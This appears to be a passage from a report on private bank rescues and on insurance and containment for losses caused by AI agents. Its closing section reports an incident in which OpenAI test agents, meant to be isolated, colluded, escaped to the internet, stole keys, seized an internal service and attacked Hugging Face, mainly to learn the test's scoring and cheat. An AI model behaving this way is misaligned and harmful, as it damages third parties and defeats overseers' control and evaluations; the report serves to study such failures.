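In his model, each bank has a project that needs $1 and later returns $R$ dollars, where $R$ is more than 1. Some banks turn out to have more than $1 to invest and others less. They cannot promise beforehand to share, because a court could not verify how much cash each bank can raise, and they cannot borrow against the project's returns. If two banks are linked, neither project succeeds unless both banks invest.

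Suppose one bank has $2 and another has nothing. Without a link, the rich bank invests $1, keeps $1 and ends up with $1 + R$. If it gave the spare dollar away, it would have only $R$, so it doesn't help. With a link, the rich bank's project is worthless unless the poor bank also invests. The rich bank can keep its $2, or give away $1, invest the other and end up with $R$, so it helps if $R$ is at least 2.

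Leitner extends this to a group of $n$ banks that all depend on one another. If bank $i$ has $e_i$ dollars, the group survives only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(e_i, R) \geq n.$$

The banks need $n$ dollars in total, and no bank will give up more than $R$, the return on its own project. Suppose there are four banks and $R$ is 2.5. If two banks have $2 each and the others have nothing, the total is $4 and all four survive. If one bank has $4 and the others have nothing, the total is the same, but the rich bank would have to give up all $4 to earn $2.50, so it keeps the money and the group collapses.

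Rescues are harder when banks can hide their cash, because a bank with money can claim to have none. In one of Leitner's two-bank examples, each bank has either $2 or nothing. If the two are equally likely and neither bank can see the other's cash, $R$ has to be at least 3, instead of 2, before a bank with money will admit to having it.

A larger group isn't always safer, either. A new member may have cash to spare or may need cash from the others. Leitner considers three banks that each have $2 with some probability and otherwise nothing, with $R$ at 2. Linking all three is best only if that probability is above about 83%. Below that, it is better to link two and leave the third on its own. These figures assume that the banks' cash holdings are independent. If a common shock leaves them all short of cash, none can help the others, and linking them only spreads the failure.

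Leitner's model fits the New York Clearing House well. He applies it to payment systems, arguing that end-of-day settlement makes banks one another's creditors for a few hours and so gives them a reason to help. Metropolitan owed the other members money in this way when it closed in 1884. The trust companies of 1907 had no such tie to the members as a group, and the clearinghouse did not help them until their troubles threatened the banks.

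The model fits 1998 less well, although Leitner uses Long-Term Capital Management as an example. He sets free riding aside by assuming that a coordinator proposes a plan and a single refusal cancels it. Every bank then knows that its own answer decides the outcome, and all of them accept. In 1998, however, Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole refused and the others went ahead. The New York Fed could gather the firms and propose a plan, as Leitner's coordinator does, but it couldn't make them believe that one refusal would cancel it.

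### When saving a debtor is worth the price

Creditors of a failing bank do not necessarily gain by rescuing it. Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and owes 100. If it closes, its creditors share the 90 and lose 10. If they put in the missing 10 instead, they get 100 back but are still out the 10 they put in.

Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, note that solvent banks have no incentive to rescue others in Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe's earlier, standard model of debts between banks, because default destroys no value in that model. When they add losses from default, they find that a consortium of banks may have both the means and the incentive to mount a rescue. If closing the invented bank destroys a fifth of its assets, for example, its creditors recover only 72 and lose 28. They would do better to spend 10 on a rescue, if they have the money.

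The rescue is worthwhile only for creditors who hold enough of the debt. Those who hold half would lose 14 in the closure and might still pay 10. Those who hold a third would lose about 9.3 and would not pay 10, because most of the benefit would go to the other creditors.

Long-Term Capital Management fits this reasoning closely, because its creditors feared the losses from a rushed sale. Marine National Bank, which the clearinghouse refused to rescue in 1884, was closer to the opposite case, because rescuing it would have cost the members a great deal and saved them little.

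Rogers and Veraart leave out the government and model rescues as mergers. *Bail-Ins and Bailouts* (Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz, 2022) points out that such a merger need not benefit the shareholders of every participating bank. This matters for Lehman because avoiding its bankruptcy was worth a great deal to the other firms as a group, but Barclays' shareholders would have taken on most of the risk, and they had not yet voted.

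### Expecting the state to pay

Bernard and colleagues add a government that cannot commit to staying out of a rescue. It first proposes a bail-in, a rescue in which creditors bear part of the cost, and says how much public money it will add. The banks then accept or refuse at the same time. If any refuse, the government can cover their share, pay for the whole rescue, or let the failures spread. It chooses the option that does the least harm to the economy. Everyone in the model can see everyone else's accounts, so the banks know in advance what the government will choose.

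The economy loses $W_N$ if the government does nothing and $W_P$ if it pays for a complete rescue. $W_P$ includes the cost of public money, because taxes do harm elsewhere. If $W_P$ is smaller than $W_N$, the banks contribute nothing, since they know the government would rather pay than allow the collapse.

Suppose a rescue takes 60 of public money, and each unit of public money costs the economy half a unit, so the full rescue costs the economy 30. If the collapse would waste 40, the government would rather fund the rescue than let it happen, and the banks can safely refuse to pay. If the collapse would waste only 20, the government's threat to do nothing is credible, and the banks have a reason to pay. This is a problem for anyone who relies on private rescues, because a more destructive failure gives the banks more reason to want a rescue but also makes them surer that the state will pay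 for one.

A credible threat is not enough. Each contributor must also pay no more than it would lose in the collapse, and its refusal must be enough to make the government abandon the plan, like the departure of one of the six firms in the earlier example. The government therefore approaches the most exposed banks first and stops as soon as their money makes the rescue worthwhile. If it asked one more bank, that bank would know the plan could go ahead without it. Sometimes the government does best by deliberately making its plan slightly wasteful, so that a single refusal would end it.

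Private rescues are easier to arrange when losses fall on a few large creditors. Bernard and colleagues tested this using 2018 stress-test data on 36 European banks. The debts between particular banks were not public, so they constructed two extreme networks, one linking every bank to every other and one with only 71 links. They then wiped out the value of the assets that HSBC, Barclays and Deutsche Bank held outside the network. Without intervention, the economy's losses were 17.9% higher in the sparse network than in the dense one. With a negotiated rescue of every bank, they were 21.3% lower in the sparse network, because the three main creditors had too much at stake to leave the rescue to others. Across all 7,140 possible choices of three failing banks, the sparse network's average advantage was 12.5%.

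These results come from a calibrated model, and others disagree about which network is best. Kanik's *From Lombard Street to Wall Street* finds that bail-ins do the most good when banks' debts are moderate in size and spread as widely as possible. The historical cases can't settle this, but they suggest that the best network depends on whether payment is voluntary. The clearinghouse in 1884 and Nasdaq Clearing in 2018 spread losses over dozens of members, who had to pay. The payers in 1998 could have refused, and each had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

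The government's part in the model only partly matches events. Before 1913 bankers had little reason to expect that the Treasury would save them, and they paid for several rescues themselves. But the trust presidents took until November 1907 to agree, even though they had no bailout to wait for. Many of them were losing deposits and may not have felt able to part with cash.

In 1998 the threat to do nothing was believable, because a default was unlikely to bring down any of the creditors, and they paid, as the model predicts. The choice of payers fits less well. Bernard and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient group of heavily exposed banks to pay. In fact most of the sixteen paid, and eleven of them paid the same amount. (Bernard and colleagues name Lehman as the second firm that refused, but Lehman put in about $100 million, and it was Crédit Agricole that paid nothing.)

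Lehman's own rescue is the hardest case to fit to the model. At least some of the bankers did not believe Henry Paulson when he ruled out public money. The model predicts that they would therefore offer nothing, but they agreed to lend. Bernard and colleagues accept that assuming complete information greatly simplifies the bargaining. In September 2008, officials were concealing their intentions and nobody knew what Lehman's property was worth. The firms may have thought a bailout was possible without being sure enough to rely on it. Or perhaps they found it easy to agree because they had not yet settled the details or paid anything.

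Some critics of the 1998 rescue would have let the hedge fund fail and helped any bank that needed cash. In the model, Bernard and colleagues find that the best public policy is sometimes to save only the banks that the first failure would bring down. A government that would do this can credibly threaten to let the first bank fail, in which case its creditors lose money unless they pay for a wider rescue. On this reasoning, being ready to lend to other banks need not rule out a private rescue, and may encourage one.

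### How organisers secured the money

Rules made before the crisis worked fastest. In both 1884 and 2018, the members had agreed to share losses before any of them knew who would fail. A member that broke the rules risked losing access to the clearinghouse, which would have cost it much more than it could gain from free riding. Bernard and colleagues consider a similar penalty, a fee for any bank that breaks a promise to contribute. The fee raises the most a bank is willing to pay by the same amount.

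But a group can compel only its own members to contribute, and doing so may make them careless. New York's more cautious banks complained of this after the city's banks pooled their reserves in 1873.

*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited* (2026) gives an example in which banks need not skimp on preparation at each other's expense. Two banks owe each other money, and each decides how much to spend on making its assets easier to borrow against in an emergency. If only one of them gets into trouble, it can use the other's assets as well as its own, so the pair needs only as much preparation as one bank would need alone. But with only two banks, each can see that its own preparation may decide whether they survive. Among the sixty banks of 1873, one bank's reserves made little difference to the total, so running them down was much more tempting.

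Without prior rules, somebody had to call the firms together, as Morgan did in 1907 and the New York Fed did in 1998. A meeting keeps firms from refusing just because they expect the others to refuse, since each can see that the others are taking part. The convener's authority also helped, because the firms expected to need Morgan's goodwill or the Fed's approval later. But a convener can't supply what the firms lack. Morgan could not persuade the trust presidents at the height of the runs, and in 2008 the officials who got twelve firms to cooperate could not find a guarantor for Lehman's trades.

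A deadline makes waiting risky because, as in the ten-firm example, a holdout gains by delay only if there is time for someone else to give in. The New York Fed's draft plan for the Lehman meeting deliberately used a deadline this way. But too little time is also a good excuse for refusing, as it was on the first evening of the 1998 talks, and a deadline can't speed up a shareholder vote that the law requires.

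Rescuers also paid more readily when they had a good chance of getting their money back. In 1884, they had collateral. First Republic's rescuers chose deposits, which rank ahead of shareholders' money, and this may be why they could raise $30 billion so quickly. But because the money was in deposits, it couldn't absorb the bank's losses.

Giving the payers ownership and control of the target can solve this problem. Suppose that in the ten-firm example the payers own the rescued target, which is worth 30 afterwards. The net cost of the rescue falls from 60 to 30, and three firms are enough to make it worthwhile. If the target is worth more than 60, no one needs persuading, because the payers make a profit even if they don't care about the failure. Free riders still avoid the loss of 12, but they miss the profit. This is roughly what happened with Knight, where investors competed to provide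 the money.

Control also lets the rescuers stop the old managers from taking big risks with the new money, as the creditors did in 1998 when they put their own staff in Long-Term Capital Management's offices. But the target's owners have to agree to such terms, and will compare them with whatever else they hope to get. The hedge fund's partners, for example, did better under the consortium's deal than they would have under Warren Buffett's offer.

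### What the successes had in common

Five of the rescues count as successes in the sense that the rescuers paid and the failure they feared did not spread: Metropolitan, the stockbrokers, Long-Term Capital Management, Knight and Nasdaq Clearing. The clearinghouse's lending in 1893 and the trust companies' loan of 1907 had mixed results.

| Condition | Successes that met it | Lehman | First Republic |
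|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers could survive losing what they put in | All five | Doubtful | Probably |
| Rescuers would suffer from the failure or profit from the rescue | All five | Yes | Yes |
| Someone could put one plan to all the rescuers | All five | Yes | Yes |
| The private commitment had a limit | All five | No, because of the guarantee | Yes |
| The kind of money suited the shortage | All five | No | No |
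| Binding rules made beforehand | Metropolitan, Nasdaq Clearing | No | No |
| Payers took control or ownership | Long-Term Capital Management, Knight | Planned, through Barclays | No |
| Officials called the firms together | Long-Term Capital Management | Yes | Not established |
| Every firm asked to pay did so | Metropolitan, Nasdaq Clearing | None paid | Not established |
| Public money or rate cuts also helped | Stockbrokers, Long-Term Capital Management | No | Yes |

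Every successful rescue had a shared interest and a common plan, but so did both failures, so these conditions look necessary but not sufficient. The successes differed from the failures more in whether the rescuers' possible loss was fixed or capped than in how willing they were to help. At Knight and Nasdaq Clearing, sales had already fixed the size of the loss. In 1998 the final loss was still uncertain, but the creditors could lose only what they had put in. Lehman, by contrast, needed an open-ended guarantee.

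The claim that rescues succeed when the kind of money suits the shortage can become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed rescue used the wrong kind. The claim is more useful when people could have judged at the time which kind was needed. The hedge fund's creditors did so in 1998, and people could have done so at First Republic because the fall in the value of its assets was already in the news.

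The list also shows that rescuers do not need unanimous agreement or time for a full examination. The 1998 rescue worked even though participation was incomplete. Only Metropolitan was inspected thoroughly enough for the members to call it solvent, and even that inspection took a single day.

### A small and famous sample

It is hard to identify causes from only five successes. Suppose a condition has no effect but is present in 80% of rescue attempts. The chance that it is present in all five successes is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If we check five such conditions, one or two will probably look essential.

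The cases are also not independent. Some of the same firms took part in the talks in both 1998 and 2008, and what they learned the first time may have affected what they did the second. The number of cases depends on how one counts. The panic of 1907 could count as one rescue, six, or the sixteen separate actions by Morgan that Moen and Rodgers list.

A more serious problem is that only some attempts left a record. Historians write about a rescue if it saved a famous firm or if its failure made a crisis worse. They seldom hear about a bank that quietly lent to a neighbour and was repaid, or one that closed after its competitors refused to help. Correia and colleagues' finding that runs seldom destroyed strong banks suggests that there were many small, successful rescues. But Bernard and colleagues observe that there have been few successful bail-ins, despite official efforts to encourage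 them. Nobody has counted the attempts, so the five successes and two failures here are almost no evidence of how often private rescues work.

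## Insurance and shared funds for losses caused by AI agents

Like the members of New York's clearinghouse, firms that buy insurance agree to share losses before anyone knows who will suffer them. They pay premiums in advance, and the insurer pays those that suffer losses. With enough insurance against losses caused by AI agents, nobody would need to assemble a consortium over a weekend to compensate the victims. In 2026, however, many insurers are seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

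A business that uses an agent can seldom pass a loss back to the model's developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A firm that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $10 million through its agent could recover at most $200,000. The rest of the loss falls on the firm, its insurer or whoever the agent harmed. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers protect their customers against claims.

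### What insurers exclude

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers might have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having charged for the risk. This is known as silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind in March 2026. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would profit from a larger market for AI insurance. His co-authors include people at insurers, OpenAI, Anthropic and the research centre GovAI.

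Silent cover may not last. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that applied in 2026 to exclude AI, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W. R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Berkley's broad exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so Berkley could refuse a claim merely because the person suing its customer alleged that AI was involved.

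The insurance broker Aon compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, the policy excluded the risk in 90, covered it in 13 and partly covered it in nine. These counts overstate the gap in cover, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk. Insurance against employment claims, for example, still covers discrimination by an AI hiring tool, although the other policies exclude it. But some risks have no cover under any of the eight types.

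Specialist insurers such as Armilla and Testudo sell AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover. Anthropic is paying five times that, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside in good years, but unless it buys cover from other insurers, the parent still pays for its own losses.

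### Why insurers can't set a price

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often losses will happen and how large they will be, then adds a margin. Insurers have little data for making these estimates for AI agents. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, to $1.5 billion, which Anthropic lost over copyright. Another loss on the list, of $25 million, came from criminals who impersonated a company's executives with AI-generated video. The copyright and impersonation losses are little help in estimating what an agent's mistakes will cost.

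Past claims also quickly become a poor guide to future losses. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims came from agents doing much shorter tasks.

Insurers often don't know which customers use agents or how carefully. Customers with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy cover, and a customer may become less careful once insured. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported mature controls over autonomous agents. The two groups answered different questions, but the results suggest that underwriters are too confident.

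Testing can fill part of this gap. An insurer can attack a customer's agent thousands of times and count the failures, which is much cheaper than waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such results in setting premiums. But an insurer cannot learn from testing one customer's agent how many other customers' agents would fail on the same day.

A single failure could cause losses for many customers at once, because their agents often depend on the same suppliers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold more than 80% of the market for the models businesses use to build agents, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. Many agents also share the same tools and ways of connecting to other software. A court ruling that made companies liable for more of their agents' actions would also raise losses for many customers simultaneously.

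Trout and colleagues give some reasons for reassurance. Most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and model developers fix known flaws quickly. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all agents, but none has yet caused a major loss. A backup is most useful when a model stops working. If the model instead keeps running and makes plausible mistakes, nobody knows to switch.

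### One shared fault in a pool of 1,000 firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance every year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. Each pays $200,000 into a pool, twice its expected loss. The pool then has $200 million, enough for 20 claims. If the losses are independent, the pool receives about ten claims in an average year. The chance of more than 20 is about 0.15%, and even then the pool would probably be only one or two claims short.

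Now suppose 300 of the firms use the same model. Each still has about a 1% chance of a loss, but half of that chance comes from a fault in the model that would hit all 300 at once. The average number of claims is almost the same as before, but when the fault occurs, those firms alone claim $3 billion, and the pool can pay them less than seven cents on the dollar.

| | Independent faults | 300 firms share a model |
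|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of claims | 3 | 21 |
| Chance that claims exceed the fund | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Likely shortfall if they do | $10 million to $20 million | About $2.9 billion |

Insurers usually make their losses more predictable by finding more customers. If faults are independent, expanding the pool to 10,000 firms reduces the standard deviation of the number of claims from 31% to 10% of the average. But if 3,000 of those firms share a model, the standard deviation stays at about 2.1 times the average, the same as in the smaller pool, because the loss from the shared fault grows tenfold along with the fund.

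Limiting each payout does little to solve this, because the problem is the number of claims. The pool also could not easily ask its members for more money, as Nasdaq Clearing did after one trader's default, because it would need about $2.9 million from each firm just after 300 of them had lost $10 million each. For now, insurers that offer AI cover protect themselves by keeping limits low and excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models.

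### Escrow and underwriting for a single job

Some proposals start with individual transactions. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. The rules for a job depend on whether the agent handles the user's money.

If an agent only writes a report, the user can lose little more than the fee. The user pays the fee into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone. An evaluator checks the work against the signed agreement, and the fee then goes to the agent's provider or back to the user.

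Escrow is not enough when an agent has to exchange currency or trade shares, because the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result. For these jobs, the user can buy cover from an underwriter, which charges a premium and may require the provider to post collateral. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays the user and recovers what it can from the collateral. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only when a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

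In the paper's simulation, the premium is

$$\Pi = p\,(M-D)(1+\lambda),$$

where $p$ is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, $M$ the user's money, $D$ the collateral and $\lambda$ the underwriter's margin. For a $100 job with $40 of collateral and a 10% chance of failure, the premium without a margin is $6. A margin of 50% raises it to $9.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Each simulated user estimated the provider's failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought cover if the expected loss was more than the premium. The chance that a provider would post the required collateral fell from 90% when the amount was negligible to 10% when it equalled the user's money. When a provider refused, half of the users went ahead without cover.

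With no margin, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished 1,412 in debt. With a 10% margin, it finished with a surplus of 3,419. With a 100% margin, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. The collateral requirement also prevented some risky jobs, which reduced failures by 12% to 23%, depending on the margin.

Underwriters do need a margin, but the insolvency that the paper presents as proof is weak evidence for this. In this part of the simulation, the underwriter knew every provider's true failure rate, so by the paper's own formulas it should have broken even on average without a margin. Its debt therefore reflects bad luck, which an underwriter with neither a margin nor savings cannot absorb.

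The 61% also leaves out the premiums users paid, and it counts every covered user as repaid even when the underwriter has run out of money. This matters more in another test, in which the underwriter failed to recognise risky jobs and charged too little, so users bought cover for as many as 82% of jobs. Their calculated losses fell by up to 91%, but the underwriter went 67,483 into debt, and a real one would have stopped paying claims long before that.

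Hua and colleagues simulated jobs that succeeded or failed independently, so they did not test what would happen if one fault affected many jobs at once. They think estimating risk will be the hardest part, and they did not base their simulated failure rates on real agents. They have released the standard's code. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, quotes Chandler Fang, a co-author of the paper, calling it "the first step".

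### Insurers that stake their own money

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurer lock up money in advance for each agent it covers. The agent would pay a premium and might put up a smaller stake of its own. In return for taking the risk, only the insurer could inspect the agent's private logs.

Under this arrangement, the insurer judges each claim first. A user who has lost money sends the insurer evidence and a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can appeal by posting a larger bond, which the insurer has to match. A verifier then decides the case, and the losing side forfeits its bond. A valid claim is paid from the insurer's stake.

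Hu and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, agents have no reason to cheat and insurers have no reason to refuse valid claims. The insurer's stake must be at least as large as the user's loss. The agent's own stake plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by cheating. If cheating would bring in $50, for example, an agent with a $20 stake must have future business worth more than $30. Appealing must also be worthwhile for the user.

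The proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, which leaves out much of the difficulty of judging an agent's work. It also assumes that misconduct is a choice. The threat of losing its stake would not stop an agent from misreading an instruction, because an agent that makes this error has not weighed its gains against its stake. The insurer would have to prevent such errors by inspecting agents well and refusing to cover unreliable ones.

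Hu and Chen leave failures with a common cause to future research. An insurer that locked up the full amount for every agent could pay even after such a failure. But covering the 300 firms in the earlier example would tie up $3 billion, and premiums would have to cover the cost of keeping that money idle. Using the same stake to cover many agents would require much less money, but a failure with a common cause could bankrupt the insurer.

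### A mutual for developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that the companies developing the most advanced models form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover the largest losses. Under their wider plan, which includes the mutual, insurers would share incident records, agree on safety standards, test agents and model catastrophes. They think the plan could make billions of dollars of cover available to businesses by 2030.

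In the mutual that Trout (2026) describes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, each developer would pay according to its activity and the risks it took, and no single member would control the board. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could require them to carry insurance and make insurers provide it through a joint company. The American nuclear industry has both a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a joint insurer, American Nuclear Insurers.

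A mutual insurer with few members can't spread risk well, and Trout accepts that pooling does little for rare catastrophes. He expects most of the benefit to come from members monitoring one another, because an accident at one developer could turn the public against them all. New York's banks had a similar motive in 1884, when they gave their clearinghouse the power to examine any member. AI developers might be more reluctant to allow inspections, since a body owned by their competitors would see their most valuable secrets.

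### Clubs modelled on shipowners' mutuals

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) uses shipping as a model for insuring losses caused by AI agents. British shipowners became liable for more kinds of harm in 1854, and ordinary insurers would not cover the added liability. The next year, shipowners formed the first mutual club to share these losses. Twelve such clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share individual claims above $10 million and jointly buy further insurance for claims up to $3.1 billion.

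Afroze proposes separate pools for AI in finance, healthcare and employment. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join if they exceeded a certain size, such as 10,000 AI-made employment decisions a year, so that careful firms could not stay out and leave only risky ones in the pool. Victims could claim from the pool without proving who was at fault, and the pool could then recover money from a negligent member. The proposal would require new laws.

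| Size of claim | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | The pool for that industry |
| $50 million to $500 million | All the pools together |
| Above $500 million | Outside insurers, paid jointly by the pools |

Sharing between the pools works if only one of them has a large loss. Suppose the healthcare pool faces a $400 million claim. It pays the first $50 million, and if the three pools split the other $350 million equally, it pays about $167 million in all. But if a fault in a common model causes a $400 million claim in each of the three industries, each pool pays $400 million, the same as without sharing. Above $500 million, the plan depends on outside insurers, many of which are trying to avoid AI losses.

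The comparison with shipping is weakest here, because one ship sinking does not make hundreds of others more likely to sink that day. Afroze does have a good answer to a different problem, which is that victims may not know whether to blame the model's developer, the company that built the agent or the business that used it.

### A state layer above private insurance

The pool in the 1,000-firm example would save about $100 million in an average year, so it would need about 30 years to save $3 billion, but the shared fault could happen in the first year. A government could pay at once and recover the money later through taxes or a charge on insurers, which no private pool can do.

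CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government layer of this kind, which would cover only catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers could bear. It notes that governments have done this before for risks that hit many customers at once. The United States began backing nuclear operators' insurance in 1957 and terrorism insurance in 2002, and Britain helped set up a terrorism pool in 1993. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cope with an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars.

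The terrorism example shows what can happen without a state layer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require such cover before they lend, so major building projects stopped. Trout and colleagues fear something similar after an AI disaster. Their worst case is a rough scenario, not a forecast, in which about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output as insurers and investors pull out.

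Nuclear power is an easier risk for a government to back than AI agents. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known locations under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses use AI agents in very different ways. A layer of government cover also creates moral hazard for insurers and developers. Fixing the private share by law in advance would at least keep them from holding out for public money, as the banks do in Bernard and colleagues' model.

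### Which schemes exist

| Scheme | Who would pay | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policies | Private insurers | On sale, with low limits |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Provider's collateral, then an underwriter | Code released; underwriting tested only in simulation |
| Insured Agents | An insurer's locked-up stake | Design and mathematical proof |
| Developers' mutual | Companies that develop advanced models | Proposed |
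| Industry pools | Sellers and users of AI systems | Proposed; needs new laws |
| State layer | Government, above a private layer | Proposed |

None of these schemes would stop a faulty agent or restore the systems it had damaged. Apart from the specialist policies, none has yet shown that it can pay real claims.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Supporters of AI insurance also hope that it will prevent accidents. But in an article that Trout quotes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks". Trout replied in an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also published.

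Trout accepts that insurance can make customers careless, but he thinks AI developers are already too careless. They are racing for a huge market, and a developer that causes a large enough disaster will go bankrupt before paying for all the damage. An insurer has to hold money to cover such a disaster, so it has a reason to demand precautions. Even if it can't distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, it can charge developers more as their business grows, which makes rapid expansion more expensive.

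Insurance against computer attacks provides evidence for both sides. Insurers sometimes sent lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because written findings could help someone prove negligence in court. This protected the insurer from claims but made the next attack harder to prevent. More recently, insurers have begun scanning customers' systems for weaknesses and requiring basic protections, such as a second check at login. But CSIS says that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security.

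Trout's historical evidence is mixed. He credits insurers with helping to halve workplace injury rates in America between 1926 and 1945, but better machinery would have reduced injuries too. His nuclear example is stronger. By the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' figure proved roughly right even though they had very little data, but they could send engineers to inspect a small number of reactors, which changed much more slowly than AI agents do.

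The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Trout agrees that insurance won't improve safety without help from the law, such as clear rules on who is liable and a duty to disclose safeguards. He also says the sceptics accept that dedicated bodies like the nuclear insurers work. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether ordinary liability insurers will check how customers use AI and charge the careful ones less. A few have started to check. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures, and Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's controls over AI before agreeing to provide cover.

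## Could AI developers jointly contain a failure among AI agents?

An insurer can compensate a company for damage that AI agents have done, but somebody has to stop the agents first. A company can usually switch off the agents it runs. Failures are hardest to contain when many companies' agents react to one another and no single operator can end the harm. If a retailer's purchasing agents and a supplier's pricing agents start responding to each other's mistakes, the retailer can switch off its own agents, but the supplier's agents will go on misleading those of other companies.

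*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with opposed goals may fight, and agents may cooperate when people want them to compete or stay apart. The third kind occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models, data and code.

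### Who can stop what

Containing a failure can involve four jobs, and different firms have the power to do them.

| Job | Who can do it | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agents | Whoever runs them, or the company that hosts their model | OpenAI stopped its tests, then shut down the models |
| Revoke credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) | The service that issued them | Hugging Face replaced its own |
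| Undo the agents' actions | The owner of the damaged system | Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, but agents had already copied private code |
| Replace a lost service | Rivals with spare capacity | Hugging Face switched to an open model when commercial ones blocked its requests |

Halting the agents isn't always enough. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had stolen and left in its network, and used them to regain control of an internal service. Containing the failure therefore required revoking the keys as well as stopping the agents that stole them.

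Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on the action. A bank may be able to reverse a payment while the money is still in the recipient's account, but nobody can reliably recall data that an agent has published. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared tools for reversing agents' actions and for tracing each action to the agent and person responsible.

### When spare capacity helps

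A bank short of cash in a panic can use money from any other bank, so banks could rescue a competitor without knowing how to run it. The AI failure most like a cash shortage is an outage, in which a developer's model stops working and its customers need another one. Rivals can help by lending or selling computing capacity.

Suppose three developers handle 40, 35 and 25 of every 100 units of agents' work, and each normally uses 80% of its capacity. If the largest fails, the other two can raise their output from 60 units to 75, which replaces only 37.5% of the lost work. That may be enough for hospitals and payment systems, if someone has decided beforehand to serve these first. To replace all 40 units, the two survivors would have to run at no more than 60% of capacity in normal times, leaving at least 40% of their expensive equipment idle.

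More capacity doesn't help if the agents are still running and doing damage. Only the firms that control the agents or the systems under attack can help then, however rich the others are. More capacity also doesn't help when a model keeps working but makes mistakes. The same model would make the same mistakes on a rival's computers, so customers would need a different model or a repaired one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

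In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and believed the test environment was isolated from the internet. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

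The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the company's own response, and could redact non-public information. The dates below therefore come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, along with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the tests; on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop |
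| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
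| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI; staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
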